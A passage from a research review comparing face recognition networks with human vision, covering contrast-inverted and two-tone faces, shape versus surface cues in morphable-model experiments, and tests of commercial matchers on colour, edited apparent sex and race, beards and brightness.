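| Krútilová | People | 94.4 | 73.2 | 2.6 |
| | CLIP | 100 | 38.5 | 0 |
| | Gemini, asked if there is a face | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| | Gemini, asked for a description | 100 | 76.9 | 12.5 |
| | Two CNN face detectors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepFace detected fewer faces than people did, but turning the pictures upside down cut detections to 67% of the upright number for both. Pictures that were hard for DeepFace also tended to be hard for people, though Zeman and colleagues describe that correlation as small. CaffeNet, which was trained on objects, showed a weaker inversion effect. In *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested recognition rather than detection. They found a larger inversion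 effect in VGG-Face, a network trained to identify people, than in an AlexNet trained on objects.

Zeman and colleagues conclude that the networks process images holistically, as a whole instead of piece by piece, but their result doesn't establish this. Turning a picture upside down changes the arrangement of its parts and also inverts each part, so a network that relied on small upright pieces would lose detections too. Scrambled faces, whose pieces stay upright but change places, would test arrangement better.

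The pilot study is too small to rank the newer systems. Gemini's 25% false alarm rate, for example, is two pictures out of eight. Still, changing the question altered Gemini's answers considerably, and both face detectors failed completely. Training on photographs of faces therefore does not guarantee that a system can detect two-tone faces.

### Why the CNNs lost so much more than people

One explanation for the CNNs' losses in the celebrity experiment is that they depend heavily on contrast polarity. Edge filters can stop responding when light and dark are swapped, and ordinary face training does not reward a network for compensating. The networks may have come to depend on polarity because they were not trained on negatives, although this lack of training is usually offered as a separate explanation. It also doesn't explain the human result, because most people have seen few negatives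 too, and the participants still recognised 70% of the faces.

Polarity cannot fully explain the results, because the CNNs still fell from 96.7% to 37.5% on the two-tone pictures with normal contrast, which mostly kept dark regions dark and light regions light. The CNNs must also have depended on the intermediate greys, or done worse because the pictures were unlike any in their training.

Jeon and colleagues added random noise to celebrity photographs and measured how much of the picture had to be signal for an observer to recognise the face. The threshold was 0.17 for people and 0.25 for an AlexNet trained on faces. The gap was wider for objects, with thresholds of 0.26 for people and 0.5 for AlexNet. The face-trained AlexNet coped with noise in faces nearly as well as people did, so general fragility is a poor explanation for its trouble with contrast-inverted faces.

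Training a network on one kind of degraded image can help it recognise other kinds. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained AlexNet and VGG19 on blurred objects and found that the networks also became better at recognising objects in noise. Noise training helped only modestly with blur, and mild noise gave much less benefit than strong noise. They did not test faces or contrast inversion. To test whether training on negatives helps with new faces, an experimenter could train a network on ordinary photographs of everyone and negatives of only some people, then test it on negatives of the others. Success would show that the network could learn to recognise negatives in general and had lacked only the training, while failure would suggest that it had learned to recognise only those particular people's negatives.

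The age of the architectures probably explains part of the gap on two-tone pictures. Milne, Lisi and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, found that AlexNet recognised none of their two-tone objects, while a much deeper CNN, NASNet-Large, did about as well as children aged four and five. Gopal and colleagues compared 75 image networks and found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet also tended to recognise more two-tone objects, but still did worse than people. A vision-language model, InstructBLIP, exceeded human accuracy when it received the same prompts as people. These tests used objects with normal contrast, so they do not show whether newer networks are also better at recognising contrast-inverted faces. Comparing old and new architectures trained on the same face photographs would answer that question.

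People may also have had more exposure to the celebrities than the networks did. FaceScrub has about 200 photographs per person, whereas a filmgoer has seen an actor move, speak and turn under many kinds of light. People can also use their memory of a particular photograph to recognize its two-tone version, which the CNNs tested by Milne and colleagues could not do. In a pilot with nine adults, recognition of two-tone objects rose from about 62% to about 92% after they saw the original photographs. The CNNs did no better on two-tone versions of their training images than on two-tone versions of new images.

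In *Horizontal face information is the main gateway*, Dumont and colleagues chose 18 actors whom most participants in an online pilot recognised, and kept the four best-recognised pictures of each. This ensures that the faces are familiar, but not that they are equally familiar to people and networks. In a stricter experiment, participants would learn new faces from the same photographs used to train the network.

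Two further controls would separate polarity from other effects of contrast inversion. Greyscale pictures rule out hue as the cause of the lost accuracy, but not the change in average brightness. Brightening or darkening ordinary photographs by the same amount would measure how much of the loss comes from brightness alone. The second control is to restore normal contrast around the eyes and leave the rest of the face inverted, which raises people's recognition from about half to more than 90%. If a network improved as much, it would probably depend on much the same light-dark relations as people. If its accuracy stayed near 24%, it would have to depend on polarity in the rest of the face as well.

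Nobody seems to have published these controls for current face recognition networks. *OODFace* (2024) reports that modern face recognition systems are still vulnerable to common image corruptions and changes in appearance, but this does not show how they would handle contrast-inverted faces. The 25% retained accuracy comes from two architectures that were more than ten years old in 2025, so it may be a poor guide to the systems in use today.

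## Faces whose shape and surface are varied separately

With computer-generated faces, an experimenter can put one person's skin on another person's head and test whether a network identifies people by the geometry of the head or by the skin. This is a more direct test than contrast inversion, which reverses a face's pigmentation and shading together, so a network's failure on negatives could come from either cue. Researchers who have swapped skin and heads in this way disagree about which cue face recognition networks rely on more.

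### An average face plus weighted components

The usual tool is a three-dimensional morphable model, which describes any face as an average face plus a list of departures from it. Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022) describe a widely used one, the Basel Face Model, in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance in morphable and image-computable models*. Its makers scanned the heads of 200 adults in three dimensions, recording the position and colour of points all over each face. They then applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the patterns along which the scanned faces differ most. They did this once for the positions and once for the colours, which gives two separate sums:

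$$\text{shape} = \bar{s} + \sum_{i=1}^{199} \alpha_i\,\sigma_i\,s_i, \qquad \text{surface} = \bar{t} + \sum_{i=1}^{199} \beta_i\,\tau_i\,t_i$$

Here *s̄* is the average geometry, and each component *s<sub>i</sub>* is a pattern of movement, such as one that widens the jaw. The value *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the standard deviation of the scanned faces along that component, and the weight *α<sub>i</sub>* is how many standard deviations a particular face is from the average along it. The second sum describes colour in the same way. The *α* weights therefore change only the head's shape, and the *β* weights change only the colour of its points. A graphics program then sets the head's angle and lighting and draws the picture.

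Shape and surface can be varied separately in the model, but they are less separate in the resulting picture. Changing the shape also changes the shading. Changing the surface can move the visible borders of the eyebrows and lips, which an observer may mistake for differences in shape. In a commentary on face models, Blauch and Behrmann (2019) similarly note that flat images of appearance, with shape supposedly removed, still contain some shape information.

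### A single trial

Suppose a model has one shape component, which widens the jaw, and one surface component, which darkens the skin. An experimenter picks a target face and makes two alternatives, each two standard deviations away from it:

| Face | Shape weight | Surface weight | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shape-altered | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Surface-altered | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

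A participant says which of two altered faces looks more like the target. Picking the surface-altered face counts as a choice by shape, because that face still has the target's shape. To test a network the same way, the experimenter runs all three pictures through it and compares their embeddings. If the target's embedding correlates at 0.80 with the surface-altered face's and at 0.70 with the shape-altered face's, the result also counts as a choice by shape.

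### Two experiments with opposite results

In *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, Strehle and Tong (2025) ran trials of this kind with faces from a morphable model, varying how far the alternatives departed from the target. In half the trials all three faces looked straight ahead, and in the other half the alternatives were turned 22.5° to one side. The network was an Inception-ResNet-V1, a CNN trained to recognise faces.

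| View of the alternatives | People choosing by shape | Network choosing by shape |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 70.1% | 60.4% |
| Turned by 22.5° | 60.1% | 58.3% |

People and the network both favoured shape overall, and the gap between them was far smaller than on object pictures with conflicting cues. When the faces they chose between were turned, people picked the one with the matching shape less often, by ten percentage points. This does not necessarily mean that they gave shape less weight, because turned faces are harder to compare and guessing moves the rate towards 50%.

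The shape preferences of people and the network were also correlated, at 0.51 for frontal views and 0.46 for turned ones. Some of this agreement would arise with almost any observer, because if one alternative has a very different head and the other has only slightly darker skin, anyone who notices both changes will choose by shape. A stricter test would compare trials in which the two changes are equally large.

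Plesko, Goldmann and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Shape vs. Texture*, finding that four state-of-the-art face recognition networks tended to favour surface over geometry. They swapped geometry and surface between synthetic identities, then compared each network's response to an identity's surface on another head with its response to that identity's head under another surface.

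They also covered parts of the face to find out which regions mattered. Recognition by surface depended more on the area around the eyes, while recognition by shape depended on regions spread more evenly over the face. When people try to recognize contrast-inverted faces, restoring normal contrast also helps most around the eyes. The networks may therefore use some of the same information as people, but covering part of a face also makes the picture unfamiliar, which alone can change a network's response.

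### The size of each change

The two experiments may disagree because they changed shape and surface by different amounts. Suppose an observer gives shape a weight *w* and surface a weight 1 − *w*, and judges each alternative by its weighted distance from the target. The observer chooses by shape when

$$w\,d_{\text{shape}} > (1 - w)\,d_{\text{surface}}$$

With *w* = 0.6 and both changes at two standard deviations, the two sides are 1.2 and 0.8, so the observer chooses by shape. If the surface change grows to four standard deviations, the right side becomes 1.6 and the same observer chooses by surface. A swap between two identities changes shape and surface by however much those two people differ in each, so one set of swaps could favour surface and another shape.

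Counting standard deviations does not solve this problem, because equal distances in the model need not look equally large. Jozwik and colleagues asked 26 people to arrange 232 pairs of Basel faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked. Perceived difference followed an S-shaped curve. It rose steeply with distance in the model for moderately distant pairs, but changed little among very close pairs or among very distant ones. Participants also often judged moderately different faces to be the same person.

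The percentage of shape choices depends on which sizes of shape and surface change the experimenter included. One remedy would be to vary the size of the surface change until an observer chooses each alternative half the time. The ratio of the two changes at that point would show how the observer weights shape relative to surface.

Even people do not give shape and surface fixed weights. In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020) built a network that estimates a face's shape and surface from a picture, then looked for the mixture of the two that best predicted people's answers in three face-matching experiments. The best weight on shape was 0.73 for ordinary faces, 0.98 when they removed the surface and 0.43 when they distorted the shape. People were right 66%, 64% and 61% of the time respectively, where guessing would give 50%.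 They evidently relied more on whichever cue was still useful, so "people prefer shape" holds only for a particular set of pictures. The weights are based on one network's estimates of shape and surface, and another network might give different values.

### The pictures, the measure and the networks

Rendering can also favour one cue. Side lighting reveals a face's shape through shading, while flat frontal lighting hides much of that shape but leaves the colours visible. Smooth computer-generated skin lacks some of the fine detail that a network could use in photographs.

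In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) show that the kind of picture can change which network best predicts human judgements. They trained six networks of the same design on different tasks and compared them with the judgements of 864 people, who ranked pairs of faces by dissimilarity. On randomly chosen photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify people from photographs predicted the judgements better than the other five. On randomly chosen Basel faces seen from various angles, four of the other five did better than it. The experiment measured agreement with people, not preference for a cue, but it suggests that results from one kind of synthetic face may not generalise to others.

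How well a network predicts people also depends on which layer is measured. For frontal Basel faces, the middle layers of Guo's networks predicted people best, whereas for photorealistic faces the late layers of the two most successful networks did. Strehle and Tong measured the final fully connected layer, which is sensible for studying what a face matcher does, but another layer might have given a different shape preference and a different correlation with people.

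The way of comparing two lists of numbers can change the answer as well. Strehle and Tong used the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing them. Face matchers usually use the cosine, which does not. Take a target with the embedding (4, 5, 6) and two alternatives:

| Alternative | Pearson correlation with target | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 1.00 | 0.975 |
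| (5, 5, 6) | 0.87 | 0.995 |

The first alternative is the closer match by correlation, and the second is closer by cosine. The two measures give almost the same result when the numbers in each list average close to zero, so the difference between them may explain little of the disagreement in practice. Both measures only rank the alternatives, while a working matcher also applies a threshold and might reject or accept both faces.

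Finally, the experiments used different networks. Inception-ResNet-V1 is an older design, and current networks may rely more on surface. Running all five networks on both sets of pictures would show whether the disagreement comes from the networks or the method. Testing people on the swapped faces would also show whether a preference for surface departs from human vision.

### Faces with no surface pattern

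Another way to test reliance on shape is to remove the surface texture and leave a plain grey head. In *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models that learn to discriminate face geometry*, Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that networks tuned on face photographs hardly generalised to a task with such faces, but networks tuned only on the textureless faces readily generalised to faces with a normal surface.

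One would expect this asymmetry if the first group had learned to use surface and the second shape. A rule based on shape still works on a face with normal skin, but a rule based on skin fails on a grey head because the skin information is missing. Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation than usual, since both groups were tested on a kind of face missing from their tuning, but it isn't ruled out. Tuning starts from a network that has already been trained, and if that training used photographs, coloured faces were more familiar to the second group than grey heads were to the first.

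Lee and colleagues also tried to teach networks geometry with ordinary coloured faces, by training them to name the emotion on a face as well as the person. A smile changes the geometry of a face but leaves most of its pigmentation alone, so skin colour is little help in recognising one. These networks relied less on surface and made more humanlike errors. After training on the expressions of just four people, they generalised to new people better than standard networks trained on hundreds of identities. The reliance on surface therefore seems to depend on which cues are useful for the training task, as the reliance on texture does in object recognition.

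Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared networks with people and marmosets, which are small monkeys, in *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*. They used a phone's depth camera to capture the faces of a man and a rhesus macaque, fitted both to the same head with the same eyes, and rendered them without colour or skin pattern. The heads varied in size, angle and lighting and appeared on photographic backgrounds. Half were upside down, and a third were contrast-inverted. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and marmosets for 250 before choosing between the two faces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

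| Observer | Correct | Share of the distance from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Four people with long practice | 91% | 82% |
| Thirty people with about 500 trials each | 77% | 53% |
| Four marmosets | 78% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 59% | 18% |
| VGG-Face, trained to identify people | 57% | 14% |

The 91% figure is a generous estimate of human ability, because Jeon and colleagues chose those four people from the group of thirty and gave them about 8,000 trials each. The figure for all thirty is a better guide to ordinary performance and is still far above the networks' figures. The marmosets also had a lot of practice. Three of them completed between 107,000 and 190,000 trials, after training in stages on similar pictures.

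Jeon and colleagues also prepared each network for the task by training a simple linear classifier on the activations of its next-to-last layer, using about 800 pictures of each face. They left the network itself unchanged. More pictures did not help. The training set contained no contrast-inverted faces, which put the classifier at some disadvantage but cannot account for the poor result. If ResNet-50 had performed at chance on the inverted third, it would have needed only about 64% on the rest to reach 59% overall.

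VGG-Face scores 99% on photographs of faces, so its 57% here is surprisingly low, especially since a man and a macaque differ in shape much more than two people do. Adding skin colour and a moderate skin pattern to the face models improved ResNet-50's accuracy, so its features evidently separate the two faces better when some surface information is present. However, the test used only one man and one macaque, so it provides little evidence about how well a network could tell two people apart by shape.

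ResNet-50 did much better, at 92.5%, in a similar test with objects. The object pictures still contained some texture, so the gap can't be attributed to the difficulty of fine facial geometry alone. The pattern of errors is more informative. On upright faces lit from above, marmosets tended to find the same pictures hard as people did, with a correlation of 0.38. The correlation between ResNet-50 and people was about 0.01.

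Contrast inversion made the grey faces harder to recognise for both people and marmosets. In people, the loss was larger than for grey models of a camel and an elephant. This bears on why people recognise contrast-inverted faces poorly. The grey heads had no skin pattern, so unnatural pigmentation can hardly explain the loss here, and disturbed shading is more likely. Earlier research that Jeon and colleagues cite found instead that contrast inversion impaired discrimination by pigmentation but not by shape. The task may explain the difference, since telling a man from a macaque across large changes of angle and lighting could depend on shading much more than telling two people apart from the front.

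### The spacing of the eyes and mouth

Face networks may still use geometry in photographs even though they fail on grey heads. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) tested this in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* by editing frontal photographs of 48 women. They moved the eyes closer together or further apart, moved the mouth up or down, or replaced the eyes or mouth with another woman's. They then compared contrasting edits, such as wide-set against close-set eyes, or one donor's mouth against another's.

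The measure was one minus the cosine between the two embeddings, so a larger number means the edit moved the embedding further. In both networks tested, changing the spacing moved the embedding more than swapping features did, and moving the mouth had the largest effect. The two networks had quite different designs, but their results for individual pairs correlated at 0.92.

The spacing edits might have changed the embeddings more simply because they were bigger. Strehle and colleagues made each one by eye, stopping when the change was just noticeable, whereas the size of a feature exchange depended on the donor. They applied the same cosine measure to the raw pixels and found that the spacing edits did change the pictures more. But from pixels to embedding, the difference grew for the spacing edits and stayed about the same for the exchanged features, so the networks amplified differences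 in spacing. The amount of amplification means little because cosines between pixels and cosines between embeddings are not on a common scale, but the contrast between the two kinds of edit is harder to dismiss.

These results fit the earlier finding by Jang and colleagues that face-trained networks are better at telling apart faces that differ in the positions of their features than faces that differ in the features themselves. They do not separate the effects of shape and surface, because exchanging a feature such as the mouth changes both outline and colour. The experiment also shows that spacing affects the embedding, but not how much accuracy depends on it. It is unclear whether people would respond in the same way. Strehle and colleagues tested no human participants, and Jozwik and colleagues found that distances between facial landmarks, and the ratios of those distances, predicted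 people's judgements of dissimilarity rather poorly.

### Whether networks and people use the same features

A network can agree with people for the wrong reason. If wide jaws usually went with dark skin in a set of faces, an observer who used only the jaw would give much the same answers as one who used only the skin. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to rule this out in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior in understandable functional features*. Fourteen participants viewed random synthetic faces six at a time, chose the one most like a colleague they pictured from memory, and rated the resemblance from 1 to 6. The experiment used four colleagues.

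Daube and colleagues trained five networks on about three million synthetic faces. Three learned to separate or classify faces, mainly by identity. The other two were autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. One reconstructed the picture it received, and the other reconstructed a frontal view, whatever the angle of the original. For each participant, separate linear models predicted the ratings from a network's numbers and from the shape or surface weights that had generated the faces.

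To find out whether a network's predictions rested on shape, Daube and colleagues measured how much information they shared with the predictions from the shape weights. If *H* is a person's ratings and *N* the network's predictions, then

$$I(H;N) = R + U_N$$

The left side is the information that the network's predictions carry about the ratings. *R* is the part that the shape weights also carry, and *U<sub>N</sub>* is the part that only the network carries. A network that predicted the ratings well from the skin would have a high total but a low *R*.

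The two autoencoders predicted people's responses best, about as well as the shape weights themselves. Networks that made better predictions tended to have a larger *R*, and adding the shape weights to an autoencoder's numbers did not improve its predictions. The networks trained on identity predicted less well, and the geometry of a face was harder to recover from their embeddings. Daube and colleagues suggest that such networks can solve their training task with a few isolated features, which would be a shortcut.

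A much simpler method, principal component analysis of the raw pixels, came close to the autoencoders at this stage. A new group of 12 people and the models then had to identify the colleagues in altered pictures. With heads turned 30° to either side, the autoencoder trained to reconstruct frontal views matched people better than the other networks did, and the pixel method did poorly. The model based on the true shape weights, which stay the same when a head turns, matched people better still. On faces aged to 80 years, the pixel method did slightly better than that autoencoder. Predicting human ratings well on one set of frontal faces is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the same features as people.

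The surface weights could not predict the ratings at all. This could mean that people judged resemblance to their colleagues by shape alone, which would be surprising because other research, cited by Jeon and colleagues, suggests that surface is the main cue for familiar faces. Blauch and Behrmann suggest instead that the face model did not represent the surface of real people faithfully, since participants in the earlier experiment that produced the ratings showed few or no consistent patterns in their use of surface. If so, participants had good reason to ignore surface, because their colleagues' skin never looked right.

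Jozwik and colleagues found no such imbalance with the Basel model, where distances in shape alone and in surface alone predicted perceived dissimilarity about equally well. But they chose their pairs by overall distance, so pairs far apart in shape were probably far apart in surface too, and either distance could have served as a proxy for the other.

The advantage of autoencoders may also depend on the use of synthetic faces. Guo and colleagues trained autoencoders and identity networks on both photographs and Basel faces, then tested them on Basel and photorealistic faces, including some pairs chosen to make the networks disagree. Over all the tests, the identity network trained on photographs was among the three best, and both autoencoders did worse. Training on identity therefore does not by itself explain why Daube's identity networks, which were trained without photographs of real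 faces, predicted poorly.

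## Tests of working face matchers for colour, apparent sex and apparent race

Companies and governments use face matchers on ordinary photographs, in which face shape, skin, hair and lighting all vary at once. Researchers can still test a single cue by removing it, editing it or choosing pairs of photographs that differ mainly in that cue.

### Matching faces without colour

In *What's color got to do with it?*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) first tested two unmodified matchers, an ArcFace network trained on colour photographs and an unnamed commercial system. They gave both police photographs of about 26,000 people, in colour and in grey. Across pairs of photographs, the similarity scores in colour and in grey had a correlation of about 0.97 for ArcFace and 0.96 for the commercial system, and neither the colour nor the grey pairs scored consistently higher. This was true for Black and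 White men and women.

They then trained networks from scratch on 3.9 million web photographs of about 205,000 people. Some photographs in this collection were already grey, and about a third of the people had at least one. These could have taught a network to ignore colour, so Bhatta and colleagues removed them, but this turned out not to affect the result. The table gives average accuracy on five standard test sets, where guessing would score 50%:

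| Network | Trained and tested in colour | Trained in grey, tested in colour | Trained and tested in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.38% | 96.13% | 96.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.28% | 97.19% | 97.34% |
| ResNet-101 | 97.45% | 97.48% | 97.44% |

Training in colour rather than grey made no measurable difference to the deepest network, ResNet-101. On a harder test set, at a false match rate of 0.01%, it recognised 97.28% of same-person pairs after training in colour and 97.24% after training in grey. The shallowest network did slightly worse without colour, perhaps because it has less capacity to learn complex features. Bhatta and colleagues compared five colour-trained networks with only one grey-trained network, so their significance tests don't account for chance variation in grey training. But the small drop also appeared with a second training method.

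Colour probably adds so little because one person's recorded skin colour varies a lot between web photographs. Bhatta and colleagues used ten photographs of each of 200 people and averaged the skin colour in each photograph. For each photograph, they checked whether the one closest in colour showed the same person. It did so more often than chance when they compared only a few people, but the advantage shrank towards zero as they added more. Colour might help more in a system that always uses the same camera and lighting.

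These results count against a simple colour shortcut in face matching, unlike the results for tissue slides and satellite images, where removing colour did substantial harm. They do not show that matchers ignore the skin, because a grey photograph still records how light or dark it is. The usual conversion is

$$g = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

where *R*, *G* and *B* are the red, green and blue values of a pixel. A cheek with the values (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) becomes 0.65, and an eyebrow with (0.3, 0.2, 0.2) becomes 0.23. The eyebrow is still darker than the cheek, whereas contrast inversion would make it lighter. A network can therefore match grey faces perfectly well and still fail on contrast-inverted ones, as FaceNet and the older CNNs did.

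Matchers also seem to be insensitive to some skin details that remain visible in greyscale photographs. For *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026) erased a mole or similar distinguishing mark from photographs of one twin in each of three pairs, and the ArcFace embedding hardly changed. People do use such marks. In an earlier experiment described in the paper, 25 people distinguished identical twins from same-person pairs with 93% accuracy, and often cited moles, freckles or scars when they were right. Twins are rare in training data, so a network gains little from learning these marks. Training also usually includes mirrored photographs, which move a mark to the other cheek, but retraining the network without them raised its accuracy on twins only from 76.5% to 78.6%, which was not a statistically reliable gain.

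### Faces changed to look like another sex or race

In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) tested six commercial systems, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, in July and August 2019. They identified the systems only by number in the results. They first ran each system on four matching tests that are hard for people, with pairs such as two photos of a male model from very different shoots.

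Hancock and colleagues then altered photographs of 170 men and 132 women. Their program computes an average White face and an average Black face from photographs marked at 179 points, and adds the difference between them to the shape and colour of an individual face. For an original face *x*, the transformed face *t* is

$$t = x + (\mu_{\text{Black}} - \mu_{\text{White}}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t - \mu_{\text{Black}} = x - \mu_{\text{White}}$$

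The new face differs from the average Black face exactly as the original differed from the average White face. To change apparent sex, they added 120% of the difference between the average male and female faces. Each system compared the transformed face with a different, unaltered photograph of the same person. In the table, the columns for ordinary pairs are simple averages over the four tests, and the other columns give the percentage of transformed faces that the system accepted as a match:

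| System | Ordinary same-person pairs accepted | Ordinary different-person pairs rejected | Men made to look female | Women made to look male | Men made to look Black | Women made to look Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 100 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 74.0 | 97.1 | 93.5 | 88.6 | 19.4 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 82.2 | 100 | 98.5 | 55.8 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 91.7 | 31.1 | 11.3 |
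| 5 | 67.0 | 98.9 | 42.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 76.0 | 93.6 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 31.8 | 18.3 |
| People | 72.5 | 73.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

System 1 made only six errors in 700 ordinary trials, but it accepted more transformed faces than almost any other system. Hancock and colleagues suggest that the networks that best learned to ignore changes in lighting, viewpoint, expression and age may also ignore a change in apparent sex or race.

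Thresholds also explain part of the pattern. System 5 accepted few transformed faces, but it also rejected a third of the ordinary same-person pairs, so its threshold was probably strict. Across the six systems, the acceptance rate for ordinary same-person pairs had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the acceptance rate after the sex change and 0.89 with the rate after the race change. When a measure of accuracy that does not depend on the threshold replaced the acceptance rate for ordinary pairs, the correlations fell to 0.78 and 0.83. With only six systems, the 0.78 could be due to chance. High accuracy does not require a system to overlook a change in apparent race, since systems 1 and 4 were about equally accurate, but system 1 accepted 76.4% of the men made to look Black and system 4 only 31.1%.

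These results could mean that the systems judge identity differently from people, since most people would surely say that a man and a woman are not the same person. The systems could also be right, because the transformation deliberately keeps what distinguishes an individual from the average, and a matcher is meant to find that individual. Hancock and colleagues call the matches "not necessarily wrong, just surprising from a human perspective". They did not show the transformed pairs to people, so the human response is a plausible assumption. They also did not pair transformed faces with photographs of other people, which would have shown directly whether the systems could still tell individuals apart. However, System 1's performance on ordinary look-alikes makes indiscriminate matching unlikely.

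The systems and people partly agreed about which ordinary pairs were difficult, with an average correlation of 0.41 for same-person pairs and 0.27 for different-person pairs. The systems agreed much more with one another, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.57 respectively. Earlier work cited by Hancock and colleagues found information about sex and race in the last layer of a network trained to identify people. A matcher may therefore encode these attributes without giving them much weight.

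Hancock and colleagues checked their pictures with a classifier from Kairos, one of the six companies, and it labelled 105 of the 132 women as male after the race change. The lower acceptance of these women may therefore reflect changes in both apparent race and apparent sex. The race change also alters both the shape and surface of a face, so one cannot tell from the results which of them led a system to reject it.

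The measured effect of changing apparent sex or skin tone also depends on the image generator used. Banerjee, Aggarwal and Ross (2022), in *Can GAN-induced Attribute Manipulations Impact Face Recognition?*, edited celebrity photographs with two generators. At a false match rate of 1%, ArcFace missed 25% of same-person pairs before editing, 47% after the first generator changed apparent sex, and 30% after the second did. Making the skin paler raised the misses to 40% with the first generator and lowered them to 18% with the second. The first generator also left more visible flaws, and even changing the hair to brown raised the misses to 34%. Much of the apparent effect of sex and skin tone therefore came from damage caused by the editing.

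### Hair and beards

Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024), in *CounterFace*, whose conference version appeared in June 2026, tried to prevent such side effects by generating many edited faces and keeping only those that passed automatic checks. The face had to look natural, show the intended change and differ in no other listed attribute. This left 11,821 pairs covering 20 changes and eight demographic groups. The table gives the false non-match rate, in percent, for Amazon's system, the open network AdaFace and the older FaceNet, with thresholds set for a false match rate of 0.1%:

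| Change | Group | Amazon | AdaFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick beard | White men | 2.7 | 2.7 | 21.3 |
| Thick beard | East Asian men | 24.0 | 32.4 | 48.0 |
| Thick beard | White women | 40.0 | 39.2 | 74.7 |
| Baldness | White men | 0 | 0 | 73.3 |
| Shoulder-length hair | White men | 0 | 0 | 7.9 |
| Shoulder-length hair | East Asian men | 28.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 |

Each figure comes from at most 75 pairs, so 2.7% means two failures. The newer systems handled baldness well but often failed when a beard appeared on a type of face that rarely has one in photographs. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that such combinations are scarce in the training data. A beard also hides the chin and jaw, but that cannot fully explain the failures, because it does so on White men too.

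Changes in skin tone did much less harm. Amazon's system missed no pairs because of them, and the other five systems mostly lost little accuracy. This suggests that skin tone alone may not explain why the systems in Hancock's study rejected so many faces after the race change, although the systems, thresholds and strength of the edits differed between the studies.

The automatic checks on the edited faces were imperfect. In a sample of accepted pairs, a majority of the human judges agreed with the checks on only 63% of pairs. The checks still mattered, because the systems missed more pairs in most categories when Ramesh and colleagues allowed other attributes to change.

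Tests on real photographs confirm that beards affect face matchers. *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test set called Hadrian, which pairs clean-shaven and fully bearded police photographs of the same man, and bearded photographs of different men. Fifteen matchers averaged 92.6% accuracy on it, compared with more than 99% on randomly chosen pairs from the same collection. Both kinds of pair are difficult because a changed beard makes two photographs of the same man less similar, while a shared beard can make photographs of different men more similar. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) found that false match rates varied widely with the facial hair in a pair, and that adjusting the threshold to the facial hairstyles greatly reduced the variation. An older evaluation, *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained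 Face Verification* (2018), had concluded that matchers were not very sensitive to facial hair, but it used broad categories such as "moustache" and "beard" rather than pairs chosen to be extreme.

Hairstyle can also mislead people. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reports that participants in a photo line-up experiment sometimes rejected genuine photographs of a suspect because the suspect's hair had changed from braids to a buzz cut. This observation was informal and did not come from a controlled comparison, but it suggests that sensitivity to hair does not by itself show that a face matcher sees faces differently from people.

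### Brightness

Matchers that don't need colour can still be sensitive to exposure. Wu and colleagues built a second test set, Eclipse, to make exposure misleading. Each same-person pair has one dark photograph and one bright one, while the photographs in each different-person pair are both dark or both bright. The same 15 matchers averaged 82.8% on Eclipse. This is a worst case, because Wu and colleagues used a matcher to find the most difficult pairs.

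*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) measured false matches across a wider range of brightness. False matches were more common when both faces were very dark or very bright, and less common when the two faces differed strongly in brightness. Extreme exposure removes detail from the skin region, which leaves less information to separate two people. In the same line of research, *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large difference in brightness also makes a matcher miss more same-person pairs.

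### Individual decisions and differences between groups

A cue can change many of a matcher's decisions without causing a difference in accuracy between groups. It can also cause such a difference when it affects the matcher in the same way for every group, if it varies more often in some groups than in others. Suppose that, in two groups, a matcher misses 1% of same-person pairs when facial hair is unchanged and 11% when it has changed. If facial hair changes in 40% of the first group's pairs and 10% of the second's, the matcher will miss 5% of pairs in the first group and 2% in the second.

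Pangelinan and colleagues found something similar with brightness. In a collection of police photographs, same-person pairs of White women scored lower on average than those of Black women. They then selected pairs so that the difference in brightness between the two photographs was the same in both groups. The gap shrank by 24% when they kept 10,000 pairs per group, and by 47% when they kept only the 1,000 most evenly lit. Many photographs of White women were overexposed. Selecting pairs gives weaker evidence than changing the brightness of a given photograph, because two equally bright photographs may also be alike in other ways, for instance if the police took them on the same day.

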